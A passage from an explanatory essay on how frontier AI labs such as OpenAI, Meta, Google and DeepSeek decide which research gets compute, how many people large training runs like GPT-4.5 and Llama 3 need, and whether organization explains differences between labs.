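Wei's colleagues only had to agree that the technique was worth a few people's time, not that it would work. The core team was three researchers, and the final sprint took two months, according to Sequoia Capital's notes on the episode. By then MathGen also had o1 to its credit, which probably helped. The three relied on systems that OpenAI's inference, scaling and training teams had already built, though, so the low headcount is slightly misleading. A researcher whose idea needs different systems has to ask for far more at the start, when she has the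 least evidence for it.

### Persuasion that carries information

Some of this persuading helps the lab choose better projects, and some only moves chips from one team to another. One way to tell is to ask whether the same pitch would have worked equally well for a bad idea. Lightman's pitch wouldn't have, because a method that didn't work wouldn't have produced his test scores. Neither would Brown's nagging, because he was proposing an experiment that could have proved him wrong. The backroom deals that Chen complains about would work equally well for a bad idea, unless the person making the deal knows something about the project.

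A respected manager's support falls somewhere in between. It is useful evidence about an idea if the manager has looked closely at the work and has been right about similar ideas before. But colleagues learn very little from it if they go along because the manager decides on their promotions. The two cases look the same from outside, and the colleagues themselves may not be sure which one they are in.

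Telling leaders that a project fits the roadmap can be informative, because they can't know every way the work might be useful. But once everyone describes their work that way, as researchers at Google often did with Gemini, the description no longer helps anyone choose between projects.

Even test results can mislead. Chen said that people at OpenAI talk about "benchmaxing", which means training a model heavily on problems that closely resemble a benchmark, so that its score rises more than its general ability. A team that needs a good score before the next allocation of chips has an obvious reason to do this. Chen's remedies include having one team write the evals and another improve the models, so that the first team succeeds by writing tests that are hard for the models. He also favours having outside organizations create some of the tests.

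If AI systems took over the research, they would presumably still need a way to share information about which ideas are good, since any lab with limited chips has to find that out. The lab would lose nothing if the rest of the work of winning support disappeared.

### The dispute over exploratory research

In early 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. The Irish Times republished the report as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). One person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said that original blue-sky research had become quite tough there, and that for anyone outside the central teams "it becomes increasingly political".

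Several people said that over the previous few months, OpenAI's leaders had often refused compute to researchers who didn't work on language models, or had given them too little to validate their research. The teams behind Sora and DALL-E, which generate video and images, felt neglected. A former senior employee said that the company was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that people doing it always felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets".

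Chen rejected this. He said that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute and investment, with hundreds of bottom-up projects on questions beyond any single product.

Chen's reply doesn't really contradict the complaint. A project can be long-term and exploratory and still be about language models, as the reasoning work was. OpenAI could spend most of its compute on research of that kind while turning down nearly everyone who wanted to work on something else. Neither side said how often OpenAI approved requests for language-model research and for other work, which one would need to know to settle the question. The critics were mostly anonymous and some had left OpenAI, while Chen was defending decisions he had helped make.

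Most worrying, some researchers received too little compute to validate their ideas. If leaders want evidence before they provide compute, but getting that evidence takes more compute than they will provide, they can't tell a good idea from a bad one. The researcher can then rely only on her reputation and friends, and she will probably call the process political even if everyone is honest.

Tworek's departure in January 2026 may be an example. After seven years at OpenAI, he wanted to work on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data without forgetting what it knew. People close to him told the Financial Times that leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, leading to a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing language-model architecture was more promising.

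If that's right, the two men had a scientific disagreement that one of them had to lose. Tworek probably had one of the best records at OpenAI, and Pachocki had backed reasoning when it was unpopular, so a strong record and an open-minded boss weren't enough to win support. Continual learning may also be harder to demonstrate at small scale. The reasoning team could use school mathematics problems to make its case, but Tworek suspects, according to Stellar Moments' summary, that continual learning needs research at a scale only a few labs can afford. None of this shows whether Pachocki was wrong to refuse.

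Tworek blamed the conditions more than any one person. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* (2026), he said that labs are under brutal pressure to have the best model, and that teams with fixed responsibilities find it hard to do research that crosses their boundaries. He also said that salaries have become so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs, so they prefer short-term wins. He thought the other large labs had the same problem. The interview, Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), describes him as finding it hard to keep doing high-risk work as OpenAI became more conservative.

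A lab's size must also matter. OpenAI had about 30 employees when Tworek joined in 2019, and he could win support for an idea by walking around and talking to people. In a lab as large as OpenAI is now, a researcher may never meet the person who decides on her project.

OpenAI has since narrowed its work further. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman discussed its decision to cut Sora in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026). Chen said in June that there were probably not many new bets left to make, because models would soon produce more of the innovations themselves. He thought a few fairly significant ideas were still worth trying before then, but that there was little time to do so. A researcher proposing a five-year project now has to persuade a leader who expects AI to be doing much of the research before the project ends.

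## How many people does a large training run need, and what must they coordinate?

A researcher who gets her idea onto the roadmap still has to fit it into a training run with everyone else's. The number of people needed varies greatly between runs. In April 2025 OpenAI published a discussion between Sam Altman and three people who had built GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time: Alex Paino, who led the machine learning side of pre-training; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, a researcher. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and "almost all of OpenAI's effort", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-made notes with quotations. But Paino thought five to ten people could by then retrain GPT-4, the model before it, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*.

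If both figures are right, most of those hundreds were doing work that a second attempt wouldn't need.

### Before the run starts

OpenAI began working on GPT-4.5 about a year before training started, knowing that a big new cluster of chips was coming. It wanted a tenfold jump over GPT-4, which required more compute than any single cluster had. According to Tootoonchian, in transcript extracts on the web page *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI therefore had to train across several clusters and bring many streams of work together in a short time.

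The machine learning and systems teams designed the model together, starting six to nine months before launch. A model's shape affects how much memory each chip needs and how much data the chips have to exchange, so a design that looks best in theory may run badly on the lab's cluster. Working together early meant the two teams could change the model to suit the machines.

Staff also had to agree on which changes to include. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the team checked whether each benefit persisted as models grew, and did several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. They were still surprised by how differently some parts of the design scaled, though the overall result was more predictable. Mark Chen told Kantrowitz (2025) that GPT-4.5 was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude", meaning it continued the trend from OpenAI's earlier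 models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) explains in more detail how small tests can settle such choices. To decide how large to make its flagship model for a fixed amount of compute, the team trained many small models and found the best size at each of several budgets. It then extended the trend to a budget 3,800 times larger than that of the biggest test, which gave a size of 402 billion parameters. The tests also showed that a slightly different size would barely affect performance, so the team settled on 405 billion.

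The Llama Team had a test that took little compute and could work for any small collection of text. Staff took a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters, finished training it on a mixture of 30% new text and 70% usual text, and checked whether it scored better. With a test like this, the people who collected the data and those who decide whether to use it can base their arguments on the same score.

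The team also avoided some decisions by keeping the design simple. It chose a standard Transformer over a mixture-of-experts model, in which only part of the network handles each piece of text, because it expected more stable training. It tried more complicated designs in preliminary experiments but didn't think the benefits were worth the added complexity. Rejecting them probably disappointed some of their inventors, but it meant that fewer new parts could interact badly.

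Eventually staff have to freeze at least the parts of the recipe that are hard to change later. Changing the number of layers halfway through a run would mean throwing away much of the work, whereas changing the data is fairly easy. During the Llama 3 run, Meta's staff increased the shares of mathematics and non-English text, added more recent web pages, and cut back on text they had come to consider poor. OpenAI's team also made changes during the GPT-4.5 run, some of which helped more than they had expected. So a researcher whose change isn't ready before the freeze may still be able to add it later, and somebody has to keep deciding which changes to make for months.

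The launch date is a compromise, because waiting until everything works would leave an expensive cluster underused, and starting too early means repairing the system while it runs. The GPT-4.5 team said that it "almost always" starts a run with many unresolved issues. New hardware makes the timing harder to judge because it fails most often early in its life, when the staff know it least.

### Dividing the work

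The credits in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) illustrate the jobs in a large pre-training run. They name 18 core contributors, whose responsibilities included throughput (how fast the chips get through the data), uptime, software correctness, hardware correctness, the dataset and execution. They also list 10 people who worked on scaling the computing cluster and 36 who worked on data. Five of the core contributors also appear in the data group, so people who belonged to both groups handled some of the coordination.

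Labs sometimes keep groups apart because more contact between them would make evaluation scores less trustworthy. At Meta, a separate team collected and processed the pre-training data for Llama 3, and had strong incentives to keep benchmark questions out of it. Only a small set of researchers who didn't help develop the model could run or see the human evaluations. The Llama Team called such organizational decisions "pivotal" and noted that technical papers rarely discuss them. Chen's rule that one team should write the evals while another improves the models serves the same purpose.

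### Keeping the run going

During pre-training, thousands of chips usually work in sync. Each processes some of the data, then they combine the results, update the model and start again. One failed chip can therefore stop the whole job, and a slow one can delay thousands of others. Staff save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so that after a failure they can restart from the last one and lose only the work done since.

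The best public record of people doing this by hand comes from OPT-175B, a language model trained by Meta. Meta released the full day-to-day logbook partly to show how much human work the training had required, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The 114-page logbook follows the on-call engineers who kept about 1,000 chips working from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. The web page *OPT-175B* estimates that useful training took up only 52% to 59% of the time.

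The engineers had to restart the run manually at least 35 times, or about every other day. The online summary *OPT* quotes Meta's estimate that the system also restarted itself more than 70 times after hardware failures. Training also diverged at times, meaning the model began getting worse instead of better. When that happens, somebody has to decide how far back to go and whether to change the settings before trying again.

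Llama 3 had far more failures but needed much less intervention by staff. Meta trained its largest version on up to 16,000 chips, and over 54 days the job stopped 466 times. Staff had planned 47 of these interruptions, for maintenance or for changes to the settings or data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. The Llama Team attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled everything else, and the run spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

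The fall from 35 to three is only a rough comparison, because the word "significantly" may exclude many small interventions from the Llama 3 count, and Meta's count of manual restarts for OPT-175B may include some easy ones. It is still a large drop for a job with sixteen times as many chips. The Llama 3 run was also more stable, with few sudden jumps in the model's errors and no need to correct for divergence.

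Specialists now teach automatic recovery. In August 2026, Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory planned a talk with about half an hour on starting a run and an hour on keeping it running, including automatic restarts (Foreman, 2026, *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*). Meta's research clusters check the health of their machines every five minutes and pass the results to the job scheduler, according to *Revisiting reliability in large-scale machine learning research clusters*.

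Software is good at recovering from a broken chip because the remedy is nearly always the same. People have more to do when it isn't clear whether anything is broken. When the GPT-4.5 team was asked what they did all day once a run had started, they mentioned "a lot of watching loss curves", which are graphs of the model's prediction errors. AI agents can now share this job. The team compared interpreting the noisier signals to reading tea leaves. About half the time, something that looked really bad turned out to be fine. They thought that rate was about right, because fewer false alarms would mean they weren't looking closely enough.

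One fault in the GPT-4.5 run crashed the job perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps. That was rare enough to tolerate easily, but the engineers refused to ignore it. They had several unexplained problems at the time, with apparently unrelated symptoms, and they voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause, which got the fewest votes, was a bug in a simple summing function in PyTorch, an open-source library that OpenAI's own code used only in unusual cases. Somebody found the bug by reading the code, and a single fix cleared up all the symptoms.

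A lab that gave each symptom to a different team could have had several groups searching separately for the same bug. The vote was a reasonable way to choose where to look first, as long as someone later checked the unpopular answers.

Early on, the project's status tracker predicted that the run would take about two years. As the engineers fixed the main problems and training sped up, the estimate fell to "something tangible", and Tootoonchian remembered everybody becoming more motivated to finish.

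### What a list of names counts

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) credits about 364 people and sorts them by what they did:

| Group | People (approximate) |
| --- | --- |
| Foundational contributors | 22 |
| Core contributors, research and scaling | 63 |
| Other contributors, research and scaling | 100 |
| Safety | 33 |
| Deployment | 127 |
| Executives | 19 |

Nearly half of these people worked on safety or deployment, or ran the company. Their work mattered to the release, but someone who adds a model to ChatGPT's menu doesn't have to agree with anyone about how the chips share data. The list also covers a long period, and includes Mira Murati and Bob McGrew, who left OpenAI months before the launch. People who worked on the project at different times never had to coordinate directly.

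Meta's list for Llama 3 is clearer about time. It names about 236 core contributors, who worked on the project for at least two-thirds of its duration, and about 320 others, who worked on it for at least a fifth. If they all worked full-time while on the project, between 220 and 450 people were on it at once, on average. This covers the whole project, including safety work and experiments with images and speech, so the pre-training run must have needed fewer. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists its contributors alphabetically without roles, so it doesn't show how they divided the work.

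An author list overstates how many people had to coordinate closely. It can also leave out people the run depended on. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on Microsoft's supercomputers, but the model's credits have no group for the Microsoft staff who kept those machines working. They also have no group for the volunteers and employees of other companies who maintain PyTorch.

### Pairs of people and Brooks's law

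The simplest measure of the coordination burden is the number of pairs of people who might need to talk. Each of n people has n − 1 colleagues, and each pair includes two people, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. When a group grows from 10 people to 300, it has 30 times as many people but almost 1,000 times as many pairs, up from 45 to 44,850.

A lab can avoid most of those conversations by dividing its staff into teams. Suppose the 300 people form thirty teams of ten, and only the team leads talk to other teams. Each team has 45 pairs of people, which makes 1,350 pairs across all the teams, and the leads form another 435 among themselves. The total is 1,785, or about 4% of the original number. Most people have nine colleagues to keep up with, but each lead has 38, which may be why leads spend so much time in meetings.

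The count treats every pair alike, though some pairs talk all day and others rarely need to. It also ignores the information lost when messages go through leads. In the GPT-4.5 run, for example, an engineer who saw one odd symptom might have needed to hear about another from someone on a different team, but their leads might not have thought either symptom worth mentioning.

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In a 1975 book he proposed what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people take time to learn the project, and they learn it from colleagues who would otherwise be working. Each new person also adds to the number of pairs of people who may need to coordinate. Some tasks can't be divided,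 however many people are available.

Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". It is about people added late in a project, so it doesn't count against OpenAI's decision to put hundreds of people on GPT-4.5 a year ahead. It applies better once a run is in trouble. Fifty new engineers couldn't have helped find the PyTorch bug until somebody had explained the code to them, though people who already knew the code could have divided up the possible causes to check.

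Modular design reduces how much engineers need to talk to each other. They divide a system into parts, agree on how the parts connect, and can then change the inside of one part without consulting the people who work on the others. When Meta added images and speech to Llama 3, it trained adapters, extra components that turn images or sound into a form the language model can use, and didn't change the language model's parameters. The people working on images therefore couldn't make the model worse at text, so they didn't need to negotiate with the people improving its text abilities. The drawback is that the language model itself learned nothing from the images.

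Tootoonchian wants something similar for hardware. He would rather the network handle its own faults and keep delivering data without his having to worry about it. Fewer problems would then reach the people training the model.

The core of a training run is much harder to divide among people, because new data, a new layer design and a new rule for updating parameters all affect the same set of numbers, so improvements can clash, as in Jeff Dean's example. Reorganizing teams can't fix this, although a simpler design like Llama 3's leaves fewer combinations to test.

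### Does a second run need fewer people?

One reason retraining GPT-4 would be so much easier than training it the first time, Selsam said, is that just finding out that someone else has done something makes it "immensely easier". A team that knows a method works can stop exploring alternatives and doesn't have to wonder whether a bad week means the whole idea is wrong.

Paino's estimate of five to ten people was a guess about a run that nobody had tried, but he also had a real example. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, a model of about GPT-4's standard, using a lot of what came out of the GPT-4.5 research programme. He said that the run itself took "a much smaller number of people", though he doesn't seem to have said how many. The project as a whole was large, even if the run itself was small. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists more than 50 core contributors with first names beginning with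 A, B, C or D alone, and it has separate leads for audio and visual perception.

OPT-175B is a good test of Selsam's reason. It had as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before Meta's run began, so Meta's engineers knew that a model of this kind could work. They still spent two months restarting the run. Knowing that OpenAI had succeeded didn't give them OpenAI's software or its experience of what goes wrong. Paino's five to ten people would have both, along with a cluster that other people maintain. They would still rely on much of the work done by the hundreds, because it is built into the tools.

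Meta's next models suggest that reusing a familiar design doesn't greatly reduce the number of people needed if the lab also makes the model much larger and adds capabilities. Llama 3 kept close to the design of Llama 2, and the Llama Team credited its better performance mostly to better data and larger scale. But *Llama 2* (2023) lists 68 contributors, while the Llama 3 paper lists about 556. Meta may have become more generous with credit, so the staff probably grew less than eightfold. Still, Llama 3 used almost fifty times as much pre-training compute and added work on tools, images and speech.

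In the same run, training on 16,000 chips was harder than anything Meta's staff had handled on much larger clusters of ordinary processors, but they rarely had to step in because they had already automated the common repairs. The number of people needed to watch a run seems to depend more on how many of its failures are familiar than on whether the model is new.

The inference therefore holds best when a lab repeats its own work, at a scale it has already mastered, with the tools it used last time. Frontier labs do this when they want a cheaper or better version of an existing model. The inference holds less well for their biggest runs, because each one is supposed to go beyond the last. By the time five people can repeat such a run, the hundreds who first worked on it have probably moved on to a larger model. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what OpenAI could keep up with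 using its existing systems, and that the next tenfold increase would need better fault tolerance.

This matters for forecasts of automated AI research. AI systems that could replace Paino's five to ten people would be useful, but they would be reproducing an old model with tools other people had built. To replace the hundreds of people, they would also have to decide which untested changes to combine, and work out what is wrong when the most popular explanation is false.

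## Does organization explain why some labs do better than others?

Meta had hundreds of researchers and thousands of chips when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model flopped, according to Fortune (2025). Ross Taylor, who had worked on reasoning for earlier Llama models before founding a startup, attributed the failure to organization. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI* that July, he claimed that most major language-model projects are "not talent-bound, but politics-bound".

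Taylor reasons that machine learning is heavily empirical, so success comes mostly from hard work, good infrastructure and enough resources to run experiments quickly. He thinks smart people will eventually figure things out, and he doesn't think the labs differ much in talent. When one lab makes a worse model than another, he usually blames the lab for failing to get resources to its talented people. He described this as his "n=1 experience".

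If Taylor is right, labs with similar chips, data and staff should get different results depending on how their leaders run them, and a lab that reorganizes without changing anything else should improve. Taylor also said that every lab is deeply chaotic and changes direction every week. Chaos that slows every lab equally can't explain why one does better than another. His claim therefore holds only if some labs cope with the chaos much better than others, which he seems to believe.

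He doesn't expect the effect to last, though. He called organizational chaos "short-term noise" compared with the growth of compute, although a year or two of it can matter a lot for someone's career. He mentioned the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where about three labs with different methods all reached the gold-medal standard.

### How much compute explains

The best statistics on this question suggest that compute matters far more at the frontier than anything particular to a company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted this equation:

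log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, corrected for guessing. The period effect measures progress shared by the whole field. The company effect measures whatever makes one developer's models consistently better for their compute, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. A company effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 raised to the power of the effect divided by 0.79. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28, for example, means that its models did as well as a typical small developer's would with 2.3 times the compute.

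The three researchers used the equation to break down the improvement from Meta's Llama 2, which scored 30.2%, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared across the field | +0.7 |
| Difference between the companies | +0.3 |
| Features of the individual models | −1.3 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

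This comparison exaggerates the growth of compute at the frontier, because GPT-4 was already out when Meta released Llama 2. Still, the company effect is only about a tenth of the compute effect. Across all the models, company effects explain 14% to 18% of the differences in performance.

Organization is only part of that share, which also includes talent, private data and engineering skill. But organization can also affect the other terms in the equation. If a lab settles an internal rivalry and pools its chips to train one model, the benefit shows up as compute. If bad coordination spoils a single model, the damage shows up in the remainder, and a model too poor to release isn't in the data. So the 14% to 18% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on organization's effect.

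The company estimates are also fragile. In the full sample, Meta's models appear about twice as compute-efficient as DeepSeek's, but among the larger models from major developers, DeepSeek's appear about seven times as efficient. The data exclude reasoning models, rely on outside estimates of compute for many of the best-known models, and stop just before Llama 4. Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After Mertens and colleagues accounted for company and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A lab's structure probably doesn't change enough between two models to explain a gap that large.

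### Meta changed almost everything at once

In *Meta Superintelligence*, the most detailed public post-mortem of Llama 4, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) put part of the blame on organization. They believe Meta made a mistake in how Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, whose release Meta delayed, handled long texts. To save memory, Meta divided the text into blocks, and the start of each block had limited access to what came before, which made long chains of thought harder. Meta lacked the tests that would have revealed the problem.

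Partway through the run, Meta also changed how it assigned text to the parts of its mixture-of-experts model, which left the model worse than if Meta had used the second method throughout. It also switched mid-run from public web data to data from its own web crawler, which staff struggled to clean. Patel and his co-authors say research directions competed and no leader decided between them. Some design choices went into the model without proper tests.

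Only that last fault is plainly organizational, but it could have caused some of the others, since a leader with clear authority might have insisted on the missing tests. Meta also changed the data mid-run when training Llama 3, and it went well, so doing this isn't in itself a sign of dysfunction.

Nathan Lambert, who trains models at the Allen Institute for AI, blamed Meta's culture more directly in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War*. He estimated that about 300 people trained OpenAI's models, while Meta probably had 1,000 and a lot of middle management. These numbers are an informed guess, since he worked at neither company. He described people with big egos lobbying to include their own slightly subpar work. Someone at a more effective organization had joked to him that you should just pay such people more to shut up.

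Meta's GenAI product group built both Llama 3 and Llama 4, which is a difficulty for the organizational explanation, because The Pragmatic Engineer calls Llama 3 Meta's most competitive language model. The group may have become more political in the year between the two models. But it also attempted a more complicated design for Llama 4, and Fortune reports that Meta had been losing top AI researchers for a year, so the gap in talent may have been larger than Taylor thought.

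Meta then reorganized repeatedly. It first split its AI staff into a products team and a group for longer-term work, including Llama, according to ETCentric's *Meta Restructures AI Ops in Wake of Llama 4 Behemoth Delay*. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta was soon planning its fourth AI restructuring in six months, according to Huang's *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*.

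Wang had sent Mark Zuckerberg a memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Zuckerberg recalled on a podcast that its first principle was "you don't need a lot of people" (Witman, 2026, *A 44-minute call and a memo*). By September the core group, TBD Lab, had about 50 members. Zuckerberg compared it to a boat in which one person who doesn't pull their weight does a lot of harm (Fortune, 2025).

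A small group also gives each researcher more compute without the company buying more chips. If 50 researchers divide a cluster equally, each gets twenty times as many chips as they would if 1,000 researchers shared it. Meta was also buying a lot of compute, and it offered recruits more compute per researcher than its rivals did.

Zuckerberg and Wang set the new direction, which they called personal superintelligence. For Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, the team listed more than 100 behaviours it wanted, with a test for each, and used the list at every review to find weak behaviours. Wang said in an interview translated in 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026) that fewer than 200 people worked on the model and product. He said Meta deliberately kept other departments from joining in, because products from large organizations often end up as a jumble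 of things that different product managers wanted.

Meta's results improved quickly. In April 2026 Muse Spark, the new division's first model, scored 52 on an index run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, compared with 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. Only models from three other companies ranked higher, according to eWeek's *Meta Debuts ‘Muse Spark’ AI, Challenging Rival Models From OpenAI, Google*. Meta introduced stronger models that October, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) described them as state of the art for personal and professional agents, which is a narrower claim than being the best overall.

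More chips can't fully explain Meta's progress. Meta expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025, but most of the 2026 spending came too late to help Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) also reported Meta's claim that its new methods match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Progress shared across labs can account for some of that gain. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over roughly two years, so a tenfold gain in one year would be unusually fast, though Maverick was a weak starting point.

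New people are a much better rival explanation. In introducing its interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the change a "complete talent reboot". Meta typically offered researchers it was poaching about $200 million over four years, according to Patel and colleagues, and took people from OpenAI and Anthropic who knew how those labs worked. Taylor himself predicted in July 2025 that the new group would probably make very good models, because its members were very smart and starting afresh was the right approach. The group's success therefore can't show whether talent or organization mattered more.

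Meta's wider engineering organization was meanwhile in turmoil. In June, Orosz (2026) wrote in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the company's leaders seemed to be following a blueprint for demolishing a successful culture. Muse Wonder still came out four months later. A lab can apparently make progress inside a troubled company, at least for a while, if its leaders protect it.

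### Google kept more of its people

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind in 2023 comes closer to a test of Taylor's claim, because Google already had many of the people and chips it needed. Before the merger, the two labs chose their own directions and built separate models. Afterwards, one set of leaders chose the direction for Gemini. Brain researchers had used credits to get chips, but the new lab gave Gemini priority. If David Luan is right that Google lost to GPT-3 because nobody could concentrate its resources, the merger was the obvious remedy.

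The merger didn't work quickly. More than two years later, Patel and colleagues still described Google's language-model efforts as "somewhat disappointing", although Lambert had already praised Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was one of the three models ahead of Muse Spark on the Artificial Analysis index. A merger could plausibly take two or three years to show results, since teams have to combine their code and learn to work together, but other causes could also explain an improvement over that time.

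Several things besides the merger of Brain and DeepMind helped Google catch up with OpenAI. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 threatened Google's search business, so Google's leaders would probably have put far more chips behind language models even if the two labs had stayed separate. Google also kept building its own chips, rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024 after he had left to found a startup, and could learn from OpenAI's reasoning models once they were public. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's reasoning work, thinks Google caught up partly because OpenAI stumbled.

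Still, the merger probably helped. Two half-sized efforts would have duplicated many experiments, and neither could have used all the company's chips for its largest run. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, most of that benefit would count as more compute.

### DeepSeek let researchers help themselves

DeepSeek is the usual example of a lab that did well with little hierarchy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, described how it worked in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Managers didn't divide up the work in advance. Researchers could use the company's chips without asking for approval, and they recruited interested colleagues themselves. Once an idea showed promise, the company's leaders put more resources behind it. Liang said one young researcher's personal interest led to multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while running.

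At DeepSeek, researchers chose the early directions, and leaders chose which ones to scale up. Noam Shazeer and Jeff Dean describe a similar process at Google, but DeepSeek researchers apparently didn't have to compete for chips at the start.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Its figure for o1, which it calls a speculative guesstimate, is ten times as high.

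Imitation could explain much of this. OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked, and several labs besides DeepSeek produced their own within months. A lab can also train on the outputs of a rival's model, which Epoch AI thinks can cut the compute it needs several-fold. Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of doing this with its model Claude. A shortage of chips is another possible cause, because it gives a lab more reason to try risky ways of using fewer.

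DeepSeek's structure may also have resulted from its circumstances. Liang's hedge fund paid for the lab, so its researchers weren't competing with paying customers for chips, and a small staff can share a cluster informally. Open access to chips is hard to keep once a lab grows and everyone wants to run large jobs. Liang's description is more than two years old and predates R1's success, so it may not describe DeepSeek today.

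### Research on large and small teams

Researchers have much better data on scientific teams in general. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology*, studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether later work treated each one as a new starting point or as a continuation of what came before. For a given paper, they counted the later papers that cited it but none of its references (a), those that cited both (b), and those that cited only its references (c). Its disruption score is:

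D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Suppose ten later papers cite this line of research. If six cite only the new paper, two cite both the new paper and the older work it builds on, and two cite only the older work, D is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that the new paper has largely replaced the older work in later citations, and a score near −1 means that later papers nearly always cite the two together.

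As team size rose from one person to 50, the disruption score of the teams' work fell by about 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Most of the effect remained in comparisons of the same people on teams of different sizes, so a preference among original people for small groups doesn't fully explain it.

Hierarchy seems to matter too. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) used about 90,000 reports by scientists of what they did on papers to estimate what share of each team led the work, and extended the estimate to more than 16 million papers. Hierarchical teams produced less novel work than flat ones and more often developed existing ideas. The same person, on a team of the same size, did more disruptive work when the team was flatter.

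These results match some of what people at the labs describe. A small group at OpenAI made the early case for reasoning models, while hundreds of people built GPT-4.5, which continued an existing trend. But a lab that wants a better model often wants development more than disruption. A low disruption score for the GPT-4.5 team would not be a criticism, because the team set out to extend a known method.

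Papers and patents don't have to fit together the way changes to a model do. Fifty small teams can publish separate papers, and readers can ignore the bad ones, but if those teams all change the same model, someone has to test the combinations and reject some of the work. Adding up the separate teams' results would leave out this testing and selection, which takes up much of a frontier lab's organizational effort.

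Nobody assigned the scientists to teams at random, and even the same person may choose a small team for a speculative idea and a large one for a project that needs a lot of equipment. The study covered teams of one to 50 people, and the GPT-4.5 team was far larger. Labs also keep many of their best ideas secret, so nobody outside can cite them. The research is a decent reason to let small groups explore, but it can't show how many people should work on a training run or how much hierarchy they need.

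### How large could the effect be?

Meta went from a flop to the top five in a year, but it had new people, new methods and more chips as well as a new structure. Taylor thinks organizational chaos slows progress only "a bit". A rough guess from Meta's case is that bad organization can set a rich lab back by about a year, perhaps longer if it keeps the lab from backing an important idea at all, as Luan believes happened at Google.

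The lasting differences between competent labs are probably smaller. In Mertens and colleagues' full sample, OpenAI's advantage over Meta is equivalent to having about 2.2 times the compute, and that includes the effects of talent, data and everything else specific to the companies. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that organization alone is worth less than a doubling of compute in ordinary times. Closing a tenfold compute gap would take far more than that. Epoch AI doubts that labs with a tenth of the compute can fully catch up, even by combining new ideas, imitation and training on rivals' outputs.

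Organization may matter more to the field's progress than to the ranking of labs. When OpenAI's leaders backed work on reasoning, other labs copied the result within months, so a comparison of labs a year later would show little of the decision's effect. Such comparisons also don't reveal problems that all labs share. If every lab wasted half its experiments because of poor allocation, none would look worse, but fixing the problem would speed up all of them.

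Nobody has measured how much organization affects a lab's performance, because there are only a few frontier labs and they rarely change one thing at a time. They usually reorganize when they are in trouble, which is also when they hire people, buy chips and copy competitors. The most useful records, such as rejected proposals and failed runs, stay inside the companies.

A lab could get better evidence by experimenting on itself. OpenAI's managers, for example, already have flexible pools of compute. The company could give randomly chosen managers larger pools for six months, taking the extra chips from central projects. People who don't know which pool each project used could then judge the results. Six months is a long time in this industry, though, and the managers with smaller pools would complain.

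## How much of this work do AI systems do today?

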